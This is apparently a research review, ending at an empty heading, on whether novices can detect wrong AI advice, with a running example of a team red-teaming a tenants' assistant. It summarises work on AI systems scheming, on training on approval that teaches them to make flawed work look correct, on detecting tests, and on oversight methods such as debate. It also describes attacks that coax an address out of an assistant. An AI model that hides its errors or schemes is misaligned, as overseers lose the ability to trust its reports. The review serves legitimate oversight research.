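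One task required people to choose which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models often recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first request sooner than people without it, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, November 2026) reports from the trial's chat transcripts that the models often gave incorrect advice. It concludes that a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Its summary chart shows the accuracy of such advice rising between mid-2025 and 2026, so repeating the trial with newer models might produce a larger gain.

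The novices often received wrong advice, but that doesn't show they failed to notice it. Hong and colleagues hypothesise that beginners may lack the knowledge to recognise wrong or incomplete answers and may not know what to ask next. They point out that the AI group came to see the models as less helpful between the second and eighth weeks, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped. That pattern could also mean that participants eventually noticed errors, or that they blamed the models for failed experiments without knowing what had gone wrong.

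The researchers also suspect that participants didn't know how to use the models well, despite four hours of training. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. But neither heavier use of the models nor more uploaded images predicted success at growing cells, so using AI more would not necessarily have helped.

### Why people do worse than the model they use

The largest gap between how models perform alone and how people perform when using them comes from medicine. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), published in *Nature Medicine*, reports a trial with 1,298 people and ten medical scenarios. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they chose. Participants had to identify the likely condition and choose a next step, such as calling an ambulance or treating themselves at home.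 The researchers also tested the models on the scenarios without participants.

| Task | Models alone | People using those models |
|---|---|---|
| Identify a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Choose the right next step | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better on either task than people who used their own sources.

The models' errors on the full scenarios explain very little of people's failure to identify conditions. People failed in more than 65.5% of cases, while the models alone failed in 5.1%, so even if nobody caught any of the models' errors, they would account for at most about 8% of the failures. But the models alone chose the wrong next step almost 44% of the time, so someone who passed on every detail and followed every recommendation would still often have chosen wrongly.

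The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a syndicated *New York Times* report, says that about half the mistakes appeared to come from users who left out important information. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains that lasted an hour but gave no further details of their severity, location or frequency. The chatbot suggested indigestion. With those details, it would probably have suggested the right answer, gallstones.

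In the same way, the letting team could get a red-teaming plan made up of single messages, because a novice may not know to mention tenants' long threads in the request.

Small differences in wording changed the advice too. Two participants described the same headache scenario, with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One mentioned a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested rest in a dark room. The other wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o told that person to go to the emergency room. Each participant saw only one reply, so neither could have learned by comparing them that "suddenly" was important.

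People could also receive good advice and not benefit from it. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the chatbots often mixed good and bad information, and that users struggled to tell them apart. Of the three February trials, the trial it describes comes closest to observing users fail to detect errors, although the university's account gives no detection rate. Free Malaysia Today's *AI chatbots give bad health advice, research finds* (2026) adds that some participants misunderstood or ignored the advice.

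The trial may overstate the problem for current users. Its scenarios were invented, and people may describe their own symptoms differently. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that it had retired the tested model and that its current models ask a follow-up question roughly six times as often. If so, missing context should cause fewer wrong answers from newer models, as long as users can answer the questions. The letting team, for example, can say how long tenants' messages are but may not know how often its grader raises a false alarm.

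### When wrong advice replaces a right answer

AI help can also lead people to replace right answers with wrong ones. The film-question experiments showed this with questions chosen because the model got them wrong. In Yi, Xie and colleagues (2026), *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education*, a chatbot's ordinary mistakes had the same effect. The researchers gave 237 university students a short course in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice, which none of them had formally studied. Of these students, 158, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o during the lesson, an assignment and a review. All the students then took an exam without it.

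On one assignment question, a student entered the correct answer, then changed it to a wrong one after receiving a wrong suggestion from GPT-4o. Yi and colleagues present this as a single case, so it doesn't show how often such reversals happen.

Across the whole group, GPT-4o was usually right on easy questions and much less reliable on medium and hard ones. Students corrected its wrong answers much more often on easy questions than on the others. Even on easy questions, most corrections matched a right answer that GPT-4o gave later. On hard questions, students almost never corrected it by themselves. They were also more likely to leave a correct GPT-4o answer unused on medium and hard questions than on easy ones.

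Despite these errors, students with access to GPT-4o scored higher on the assignment, on average, than those without it, at every level of prior knowledge. But on the exam, students who had mostly copied GPT-4o's answers did little better than the group without AI. Those who had tried problems first, checked the answers or corrected errors did better. Students chose how to use the chatbot, and those with more prior knowledge were more likely to use it in these ways, so the difference in exam scores may partly reflect ability.

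### What the letting team could gain

The letting team has most to gain from AI help on tasks where it would almost certainly fail alone and can give the AI system everything it needs. One such task is correcting the reported failure rate for a grader's false alarms. If the five have already measured the grader's error rates on suitable replies, they can supply all the figures, and a current AI system will probably do the calculation better than they would. They might miss an occasional mistake and still be better off than without its help.

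The five have less reason to expect a gain on a question like whether the assistant is ready for tenants. The answer depends on how tenants write, what the agencies have promised and how the tests worked, and the five may not know which of these facts to mention. The medical trial suggests that people can lose most of the benefit of a model's ability when they have to choose what to tell it. Letting the model make the whole decision wouldn't solve the problem, because someone would still have to supply the facts. When researchers in the trials tested the models alone, they had already put the relevant information in the questions.

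Doing better with AI than alone also doesn't make the result good enough to use. The biology novices roughly tripled their accuracy but were still wrong most of the time. Similarly, a red-teaming plan can be much better than anything the five could have written alone and still miss the attack that exposes a tenant's address.

Uplift studies compare people using AI to similar people doing the same task without it, but the letting team could also hire a specialist or decide not to add the assistant. If the five would have dropped the project without AI help, a better red-teaming plan could leave tenants worse off, because the team would launch an assistant that would otherwise not exist.

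The team might get better at using advice with experience. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy after a few rounds in which they learned the right answers, though the paper notes that such feedback may be rare in practice. The five would get feedback quickly on a script that has to find 500 old letters, since they can count and read the results, but they would seldom get it on a decision to leave a whole type of attack out of the plan.

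## Are errors harder to notice in alignment work than in the fields studied?

The experiments on novices could measure missed errors because the researchers already had the right answers. They knew which moles were melanomas, what colour the uniform was and which faults they had planted in the wine script. Nobody already knows whether the letting team's assistant is safe for tenants. Wrong advice may therefore be harder to notice than errors were in the experiments, although some of the team's tasks are probably easier to check than a photograph of a mole.

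In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that people will miss serious errors in alignment research and that using AI to do the research will make this worse. They examine a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research needed to align each new generation of AI, up to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Before each release, the developers need an "overall safety assessment", which estimates how likely the new system is to be scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research are not scheming, so they are concerned about research that looks convincing but is unintentionally wrong.

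The first premise is that developers can't measure alignment directly. They would have to give a powerful system the chance to cause serious harm to see whether it would. They therefore use proxies, such as honesty tests, red-teaming results, readings of a model's internal activity and experiments on weaker models.

Someone then has to judge what a good result on a proxy implies about the system's behaviour in use. Bowkis and colleagues consider this a hard-to-supervise task. They borrow a distinction from the alignment researcher Jan Leike between crisp and fuzzy tasks. Crisp tasks, such as writing the code for an experiment, have clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on them. Fuzzy tasks, such as deciding what a research paper implies, lack such criteria. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a bus in a picture without being able to define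 exactly what makes the picture show one. On a hard-to-supervise task, human judgement is systematically flawed, so adding reviewers with the same blind spot doesn't help.

Human approval therefore doesn't show that the work is correct. An AI system trained on approval learns to repeat the mistakes people approve of, and later reviewers tend to miss those mistakes too.

In most fields, further work eventually exposes such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not have time for such a correction, because a misaligned system could be in use before anyone finds the error.

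The argument depends mostly on the claim that people systematically misjudge proxies, which Bowkis and colleagues do not measure. The aether example shows that a whole field can be wrong, but not how often alignment researchers are. SWE-bench Verified is a more relevant example, since expert reviewers passed many flawed problems. But a later review found the flaws, so the task was hard to supervise but not beyond human judgement.

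### Why an AI system's errors may be harder to find

Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect an AI system's mistakes to be harder to find than a human researcher's. One is optimisation pressure. Training on human approval removes the errors that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.

Suppose an AI system makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. Training then removes 45 of the obvious errors but only 5 of the subtle ones.

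| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Detection rate | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 18% | 41 |

As when the letting team switched to a better AI system, the detection rate falls but fewer errors get through. This does harm if reviewers check less carefully because the work looks cleaner, or if training also teaches the system to make wrong work look right. In the Redwood Research essay, Greenblatt suspects that training has already taught systems to do this on tasks that are hard to check.

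AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would make. An agent building a test for scheming might name the file `scheming_test.py`, which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do that, so a reviewer might not look for it. Experience with human mistakes is less useful for catching unfamiliar ones, which could narrow the gap between experts and novices.

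AI agents can also produce more research than people can read closely, and reviewers miss more errors when they hurry. A team of five could easily receive 200 attack messages, 500 graded conversations and a long report in one afternoon.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect that aligning a superintelligence may depend on arguments that no human can follow. The letting team's AI system won't produce arguments like that, but a novice can be unable to follow much simpler ones. The five may be unable to check a correct explanation of how false alarms distort a failure rate, although a statistician could check it for them.

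The last reason is that AI systems' errors are more likely to be correlated, because copies of one model share their training and different models share much of their training data.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues illustrate the last problem with ten research papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, scheming looks very unlikely. But all ten may rest on the same unproven assumption, such as one theory of why AI assistants behave in humanlike ways, and if that theory is wrong, none of the papers is strong evidence.

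Some invented numbers show the size of the effect. Suppose a reader begins by thinking that scheming is as likely as not, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming as if it is. Ten independent papers multiply the odds against scheming by 2^10, or 1,024, which brings the probability of scheming down to about 0.1%. Now suppose there is still a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case the papers are worthless and the probability stays at 50%:

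0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.05

The probability of scheming is now about 5%, roughly 50 times the first estimate. Ten more papers that rely on the same assumption would hardly change this estimate, because nearly all of the 5% comes from the case in which every paper fails.

This can happen even if none of the papers contains a mistake, because the mistake is in how someone combines them. Some connections between papers are easy to see, such as a shared technique, but others are unknown. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even if no two of them appear to. Choosing a few key papers makes them simpler to combine, but if an AI system chooses them, the result depends on its judgement of which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from forecasting and safety engineering, where specialists already map how pieces of evidence depend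 on each other.

The letting team could collect four reassuring signs before its launch: 200 test attacks that all failed, a low failure rate reported by the grader, a favourable opinion from a second AI system, and the support lead's failure to trick the assistant in half an hour. If everyone assumed that tenants send one message at a time, none of this is evidence about how the assistant handles long threads. Somebody has to think of that assumption, because rechecking each result wouldn't reveal it.

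### From superintelligence to a tenants' assistant

Bowkis and colleagues write about expert reviewers and systems that may exceed human ability, so applying their argument to five novices with an ordinary chatbot is an inference. They describe many current errors as relatively easy to catch. They say the same of misalignment in current models, which often state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. They don't claim that most of today's errors go unnoticed, that every alignment task is hard to supervise, or that automated research is bound to fail.

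The novices could still be worse off than the experts. As a substitute for tasks that are hard for everyone, Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on tasks that an expert can supervise easily and a non-expert can't. Judging a red-teaming plan for a tenants' assistant is probably such a task, so the five may have the same problem with an ordinary model that Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to have with a very advanced one. The proposed experiments could test this by comparing non-experts' judgements with an expert's.

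Some of an expert's knowledge is tacit, meaning they can use it but can't put all of it into words. An experienced red-teamer can tell the five to include long conversations, but probably can't list everything that makes a plan look thin. People build tacit knowledge by making many judgements and finding out which were wrong. When outcomes are slow or invisible, they learn little, however long they stay in the job.

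This limits experts as well. Bowkis and colleagues point out that repeated testing corrects errors less effectively in psychology than in physics, because psychologists find it harder to verify a hypothesis with confidence. Novices should therefore trail experts most on questions where experts have had plenty of feedback, and less where experts disagree. But if the gap is small because experts are unreliable too, it does not mean novices detect errors well.

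In other ways the five are better placed than a developer of superintelligence. They can try the assistant with one agency, read every conversation and switch it off if something goes wrong. They can therefore correct some errors later, which Bowkis and colleagues fear alignment researchers won't be able to do. But other errors can't be undone, such as giving a tenant's address to a stranger.

### How soon a mistake would show

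Much of the team's work also has clear criteria for success. The order below puts the quickest and clearest signs first and is an inference from the examples in earlier sections.

| Task | When a mistake would probably show | How clear the sign would be |
|---|---|---|
| Writing a script to pull 500 letters from the archive | Within minutes | Clear, because the count or the letters are wrong |
| Retraining the assistant so that fewer of 500 set messages obtain an address | Within hours | Clear for those messages only |
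| Splitting the archive into training and test letters | When an agency with new templates joins | Fairly clear, but the team may blame the agency's letters |
| Leaving angry complaints out of the training data | When angry tenants write in | Mixed, since poor replies have many possible causes |
| Leaving a kind of attack out of the plan | When somebody uses it | Clear if the victim finds out and complains |
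| Overlooking a bias against some applicants | Perhaps never | None in any single conversation |
| Deciding that the assistant is ready | Perhaps never | Weak, because an unsafe assistant can also have a quiet month |

For the first two tasks, the five may notice errors more often than the people in the film or melanoma experiments, because a script gives them a result to look at, while those participants had only the advice and their own judgement. For the tasks at the other end of the table, the five may do worse than those participants. An applicant who gets a discouraging reply sees one conversation and can't tell that applicants with other names got warmer replies. Someone would have to compare many conversations to find the pattern, and a team that doesn't suspect it has no reason to do so.

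People may not learn from feedback even when they get plenty of it. The doctors who tested the invented drug saw every outcome and still believed the faulty labels.

The clear tasks also have unclear parts. According to Bowkis and colleagues, automated red teaming looks clear-cut but requires decisions about which behaviours to look for, how to set up the test, how to interpret what the model did and how to present the results. The team can count within hours how many of the 500 messages succeed, but judging whether they are the right 500 messages belongs much lower in the table.

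### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (April 2025) gives a more hopeful account, sorting research by how people evaluate it. In "number-go-up" work, they check whether a precise measure has improved, as Anthropic's automated researchers did with their benchmarks. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound and whether the explanation fits the data. These questions are fuzzier, but experiments and mathematics constrain the answers, and Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of answering them. In "conceptual research", such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker.

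A lot of alignment research is normal science by this standard. It has an advantage over biology, because researchers can run experiments on a model at computer speed and examine its internal workings. Carlsmith therefore expects that people can evaluate this kind of work when AI systems do it, and then use it to develop better ways of evaluating conceptual research. He accepts that a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to use, is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different sorts of evidence into an accurate estimate of risk.

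Bowkis and colleagues would attribute more of the difficulty to the experiments themselves, because each one involves many judgement calls. The two papers that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for Kirgis and colleagues support both views. The agents drew unsound conclusions from their experiments, as Bowkis and colleagues would expect, but the expert reviewers saw what was wrong, so people with the right knowledge could evaluate the work. Neither result suggests that a novice could have evaluated it.

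Carlsmith also separates evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. A physicist can check a string theory textbook by reading it, while a non-physicist has to rely on the professors' reputation and on peer review. People usually combine the two, as a detective does when a suspect gives a long, consistent alibi. The alibi is evidence of honesty only because most people couldn't invent that much consistent detail, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would prove very little.

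Even an ordinary AI system weakens that kind of evidence. If a junior colleague gave the letting team a 20-page red-teaming plan, its length and organization would suggest that the colleague had spent days thinking about tenants. An AI system can write the same 20 pages in a minute, so the team can't draw that conclusion. Novices rely on such signs more than experts do because they are less able to judge the plan itself.

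Expert opinion is not always a reliable standard either. Carlsmith notes that people disagree about which existing alignment research is good, and that this raises the question of whose judgement an AI system should match. If two specialists would give the letting team opposite verdicts on its launch, the team's failure to spot the "wrong" one is only weak evidence that it can't detect bad advice. The specialists would probably still agree that a test consisting only of single messages is inadequate.

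### Can people outsource work they cannot do?

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) argues that the main obstacle is the ignorance of the person asking. He begins with a comedy sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to each other, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert can't make the client see that this is impossible.

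Clients who don't understand the work can't say what they need. They also can't tell an expert from a confident impostor, and for the same reason they can't reliably prompt or train an AI system to produce expert work instead of an imitation. They often don't notice when the work fails, so they can't improve it by trial and error. In Wentworth's example, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its proposal. A colleague inspects the model's internals and finds no deception, so their boss trusts the answer, and nobody notices that the model only predicted what text usually follows such a question. That example fits the models of 2023 better than current ones, but Wentworth expected most real failures to be subtler.

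In the replies to the post, Jonathan Paulson objected that this proves too much, because people outsource intellectual work all the time. He argued that checking work is often easier than doing it, and that Apple makes iPhones even though Tim Cook couldn't design one alone. Wentworth answered that in most successful cases the client could have done the work, only wanted to keep up appearances, or bought a standard product whose quality other experts could judge. For instance, patients are easily fooled by placebos, but other doctors have some idea of what should work.

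A letting company that buys a routine security scan is in the standard-product position. Red teaming a new assistant is less standard.

Another commenter, DirectedEvolution, argued that clients can outsource even unusual work if they can verify the result, as with the Moon landing, where anyone could see that the astronauts had landed and come back. Wentworth mostly agreed, and DirectedEvolution accepted that alignment currently has no equivalent test. Simon Fischer said that a client can click through an app to see if it works. Wentworth replied that his uncle, who runs a septic business, had hired someone to build a customer-tracking app and got a mess. Fischer said that a person doesn't need to know how to code to see that an app is slow and buggy. Wentworth agreed, but said that his uncle would have needed to know how to code to choose a good developer.

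The letting team might not even get as far as the uncle did. A slow assistant annoys its users at once, but an assistant that gives out an address after nine friendly messages seems to work perfectly until someone sends it that many.

Vanessa Kosoy, who reviewed *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, also thought that Wentworth had neglected the best opposing argument. Understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, so a client who moves slowly and thinks hard about each proposal could gain something from an AI expert. One could also train the AI to explain itself as clearly as possible. But she pointed out that people who don't understand alignment can't test whether those explanations stay reliable on that subject, and that a reckless developer could ask its own AI for advice and get a reckless plan.

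Jan Leike expressed the same hope in a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, saying that evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In his later post *Alignment is not solved*, he adds that the problem increasingly looks solvable. Wentworth came to see the ease of evaluation as the centre of the dispute. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he guesses that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks solutions are generally easy to verify, and says that if he agreed, most of his views on AI would match Christiano's.

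Leike's principle compares the difficulty of checking work with that of doing it, but the team's safety depends on how well it can check. Checking can be easier than doing and still be too hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the five team members would write an adequate red-teaming plan 5% of the time and recognise an inadequate one 20% of the time. They would succeed at checking four times as often as at writing, but would still accept four out of five inadequate plans.

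The trial with written biology problems is partial evidence against Wentworth, because novices did much better with AI help on questions they could hardly answer alone. But they were often wrong even when they said they were certain, which fits his warning that clients don't recognise failure.

Wentworth advises clients to learn more about the work themselves, and he expects partial knowledge to help partially. He was advising people who hope to align systems smarter than humans, and he doubted that anyone would soon be a proper expert in that. The letting team needs to know much less. If one of the five had once watched a chatbot give way in a long conversation, that person would probably find a plan of 200 single messages incomplete.

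## Which ways of presenting or reviewing advice help a beginner judge it?

People who can't judge a red-teaming plan by reading it can try to judge the adviser instead. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman named five kinds of evidence a layperson could use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them (including formal qualifications), their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman had human experts in mind, but Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, points out that people now face a similar choice among AI "pseudoexperts".

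### Judging the adviser

An expert's argument rests mostly on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, which a layperson can't assess. But the layperson can still watch two experts debate. If one answers every objection and the other has no reply, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that speed and polish are poor signs of knowledge, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses have them too. They are worse signs in an AI system, which can produce a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, whether or not a good reply exists.

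Qualifications help a beginner judge advice because established experts have checked that the holder knows the methods and basic facts of the field. The nearest equivalent for an AI system is its benchmark results. These cover only the benchmark's own tasks, and the letting-software team is unlikely to find a score for planning attacks on a tenants' assistant.

Interests are often easier for a layperson to discover. Goldman cites Friedberg and colleagues (1999), who found unfavourable conclusions in 38% of the studies of new cancer drugs funded by nonprofit organisations, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. The five know that their adviser's developer sells access to it and that AI systems tend to agree with their users. But both facts apply to every answer the system gives, so they can't help the five pick out the bad ones.

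Goldman thought that track records might be the layperson's best evidence. Few people in 2000 could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see the answer. A layperson who knows no astronomy can still recognise that somebody who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't. An AI system can build such a record with the letting team by writing scripts that work, but not by recommending which attacks to leave out, because the team would seldom learn whether those recommendations were right. A good record on scripts is also little evidence of how good the system's red-teaming plans are, and the developer may replace the model before the record is long enough to be useful.

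*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a reply to Goldman, argues that novices can't use such criteria as they need to without real expertise. Goldman himself called his conclusion "decidedly mixed". His problem also assumes two experts who disagree, so the layperson knows that at least one of them must be wrong. The five usually have only one adviser, and so no such warning.

### Catching errors or trusting less

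The other approach is to change how the team receives the advice or who reviews it first. Any such aid can raise the detection rate just by making people suspicious of all advice, since a team that rejects everything detects all the wrong advice.

In the earlier example, the five received 40 pieces of advice, of which 4 were wrong. If a stern warning made them reject an extra 20% of whatever they received, they would on average catch 0.8 more wrong pieces and reject 7.2 more right ones. An aid is worth having only if it increases rejection of wrong advice more than rejection of right advice, so an experiment has to measure both.

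### Explanations

Asking the AI system to explain its advice is the easiest aid to try, but it can backfire with lay people. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with photographs of skin, written explanations led members of the public to follow the system more, whether it was right or wrong.

Other experiments have had different results. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises earlier studies in which explanations increased over-reliance, and others in which they reduced it because checking the AI's output was easy compared with doing the task alone.

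Some of the letting team's work meets that condition. If the AI system explains that its script selects letters by the date in the first line, an engineer can open ten letters and see whether the date is there. Knowing where to look should help the engineer catch a mistake. If the system explains that 200 single messages are enough because tenants usually ask short questions, the support lead can confirm that they do, but this doesn't show how attackers would behave.

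### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means designing a task so that people have to think before they can accept a recommendation. A common method is to make them commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Liu and Gao list it among the measures that have reduced over-reliance. But whether Xu and colleagues' lay participants answered before or after seeing the AI's advice made no statistically significant difference, after adjustment, to how much they deferred to it.

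AI advice can still sway people who answer a question themselves first. In two experiments in *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), participants recorded an answer and their confidence in it before hearing from an AI system. In one experiment, the probability they typically gave to the AI's answer then rose from 53% to 81%. Because everyone answered first, the experiment can't show whether they would have deferred more if they hadn't.

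The method takes time and may make people cling to a bad first answer. Recchia and colleagues' participants were right 55% of the time on their own, while the AI system was right 75% of the time. Participants who always kept their first answer would therefore have been about 20 percentage points less accurate than if they had copied the AI.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's can only bring out knowledge that people already have. The support lead could spend an hour listing the ways callers have tried to get other people's details, then look for each one in the AI's plan. If the list includes long, friendly conversations and the plan doesn't, the lead will notice the omission. The same person would probably have nothing to write if asked to estimate a grader's false-alarm rate, but the team would then know that it has no independent basis for accepting the AI's figure.

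### Arguments for both answers

A team with one AI adviser can ask it to argue both sides, which creates the kind of disagreement that Goldman's layperson starts with. The idea comes from research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways for people to check AI systems more capable than themselves. In 2018 Irving and colleagues proposed "debate", in which two copies of a powerful model argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Debate works only if true claims are easier to defend than false ones.

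Recchia and colleagues describe early experiments that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single AI argues for one answer. Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024) found that judges did better with debate. But the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so judges who trusted it did badly. Khan and colleagues also found that stronger consultants made judges less accurate, because the judges agreed with them more often.

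An ordinary AI adviser argues for the answer it prefers, which is usually right. Kenton and colleagues (2024) compared this arrangement, called open consultancy, with debate, using weak AI models as the judges. Debate had no consistent advantage. The judges did better with debate when the AI's preferred answer was wrong and worse when it was right, which is what would happen if debate simply made them trust the AI less.

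In an earlier, more hopeful study, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who could question a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suspect that many participants answered what they already knew and deferred to the model on the rest. That strategy can outperform both the person and the model alone even if nobody recognises a bad argument. It helps novices less, since they have little knowledge to add.

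For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few people know: contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recruited 192 people online, and each person answered four two-choice questions, one on each subject. When the researchers asked the AI system the same questions directly, it got exactly three of the four right. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time. After recording a first answer, half of them read two arguments by the AI, one for each possible answer. Everyone then questioned the AI freely and gave a final answer.

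| Who answered | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the AI | 55% |
| Participants afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The AI alone | 75% |

The planned tests found no overall benefit from the two arguments, so the difference between 69% and 73% may be chance. In an unplanned comparison, people who had read both arguments were more accurate on the questions that the AI got wrong, with no matching loss on the questions it got right. If the whole difference came from the quarter of questions with wrong AI answers, the gain on those questions would be about 16 percentage points. The unplanned comparison needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

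People who had read both arguments moved less towards the AI's answer on average, but this could reflect a general loss of trust rather than a better ability to detect errors. The researchers had expected the arguments to widen the gap between how far people moved towards right answers and how far they moved towards wrong ones, but found no evidence that they did.

Lower trust could have raised accuracy anyway, because the researchers scored people as right if they gave the correct answer a probability above 50%. Someone whose confidence in a right answer falls from 95% to 75% is still scored as right, but someone whose confidence in a wrong answer falls from 60% to 45% switches from wrong to right. People were already less convinced by the AI's wrong answers, so their confidence in those was probably more often close to 50%. Lower trust could also explain why the group without the arguments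 had better Brier scores, which penalise both confidence in wrong answers and doubt about right ones. The AI was right three quarters of the time, so doubting it would usually worsen the score.

The transcripts give a better idea of how often people found an error. Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the AI's direct answer was wrong. The final answer was right in 72 cases (37.5%), below the 50% expected from a coin toss. In 20 of the 72, the AI had changed sides and argued for the right answer during the conversation. Another 12 had various explanations, such as people apparently selecting the opposite of what they meant. In the other 40, about a fifth of all 192 cases, the person had drawn contradictions out of the AI or pieced the answer together from several replies.

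That fifth may not hold for current systems. The experiments used OpenAI models from 2023, and Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't work against a model whose mistakes are consistent.

Still, the letting team would lose little by asking for the best case for and against its assistant being ready. The case against might include long conversations, even if nobody on the team had thought of them. In Okumura's experiment, by contrast, the follow-up request specified the kind of flaw to look for. The five shouldn't expect to judge which case is stronger, but they would have a list of objections to investigate or show a specialist.

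### Lists of things to check

Recchia and colleagues' second experiment gave people more time and better tools. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 questions from similar subjects. For each question, they recorded a first opinion, read an answer and explanation by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online without other AI systems. Half also received a list of points to research, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

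The lists did not help. People who had them answered 73% of the questions correctly, and people without them 74%. In the first wave of the experiment, the group with lists did slightly but significantly worse. In the second wave, which paid $15 for each correct answer, the groups did about equally well.

The lists made people more doubtful of GPT-4's advice only when the advice was right. In those cases, the group with lists moved towards GPT-4's answer less than the group without them. When the answer was wrong, both groups moved towards it by the same amount.

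One question suggests why. It asked which of two Lojban sentences better translated "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The sentences differed in one word, which GPT-4 translated as "cry" in one and "scream" in the other. Two of the six points on the list concerned those words. Two others concerned phrases that appeared in both sentences, so nothing people learned about them could help them choose. Experts judged that only about 40% of all the points were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

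Researching GPT-4's answers also made people more confident in them, even when they were wrong, though confidence rose more for right answers. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. If nine of an explanation's ten claims are true, someone who looks up four will probably find that all four are true and take them as reasons to believe the conclusion.

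Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They got 73% right on average, about the same as the others, but their scores were far more spread out: two got 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two others got 50% and 58%. Seeing the answers seems to have moved people's scores towards GPT-4's own 75%, as would happen if they deferred to it. A group of ten is weak evidence, but it suggests that seeing an AI answer can lower a good researcher's score as well as raise a poor one's.

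A list can also mislead an AI reviewer. In a small preliminary test, Liu and Gao asked a model to judge 30 pairs of program functions, each with one vulnerable version and one repaired version. The model judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs when it reasoned step by step, but in only 5 or 6 when it had to work through a checklist of conditions, because it declared more functions safe after finishing the list. The letting team could likewise accept a red-teaming plan too readily after ticking off every heading.

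### Training

Training can teach people about AI systems or about the subject of the advice. Recchia and colleagues' first experiment included a little training about AI, in a tutorial that took participants a median of 18 minutes. It taught them to ask the AI for specific facts before asking for an answer, to present each possible answer as a separate true-or-false question, and to request detailed reasoning. Participants still ended up less accurate than the AI alone. Since everyone received the tutorial, the experiment doesn't show how much it helped.

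A longer course could do more, but like a warning to be careful, it wouldn't teach the five what they need to know to recognise an error. Where they lack that knowledge, the course may just make them trust all advice less.

Subject training could give beginners the knowledge they lack, and how they are taught seems to matter. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) taught 400 adults, all of whom had failed a similar problem, to turn word problems about fences into equations. After each attempt, participants saw the correct equation alone, saw it with either a general explanation or one that an AI had tailored to their mistake, or worked towards the answer with an AI tutor that asked questions and withheld the solution.

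People who worked with the tutor corrected 64% of their errors in the conversation. On later test questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations. The researchers had predicted no gain, but this one was modest, and working with the tutor took nearly twice as long. Tailored explanations showed no benefit over general ones, and neither kind was reliably better than just seeing the correct answer. The experiment measured learning, and participants did not have to judge doubtful advice.

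This suggests that the letting team will learn less from reading an AI system's explanations of red teaming than from finding flaws in plans and having someone confirm or correct each attempt. But the tutor in the experiment had the correct equation for every problem. A general-purpose AI system has no such set of correct answers for a red-teaming plan, and if it shares the misconception behind the plan, its questions will lead the team to the same mistake. A specialist would therefore have to choose the practice plans and mark their flaws.

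### A second AI reviewer

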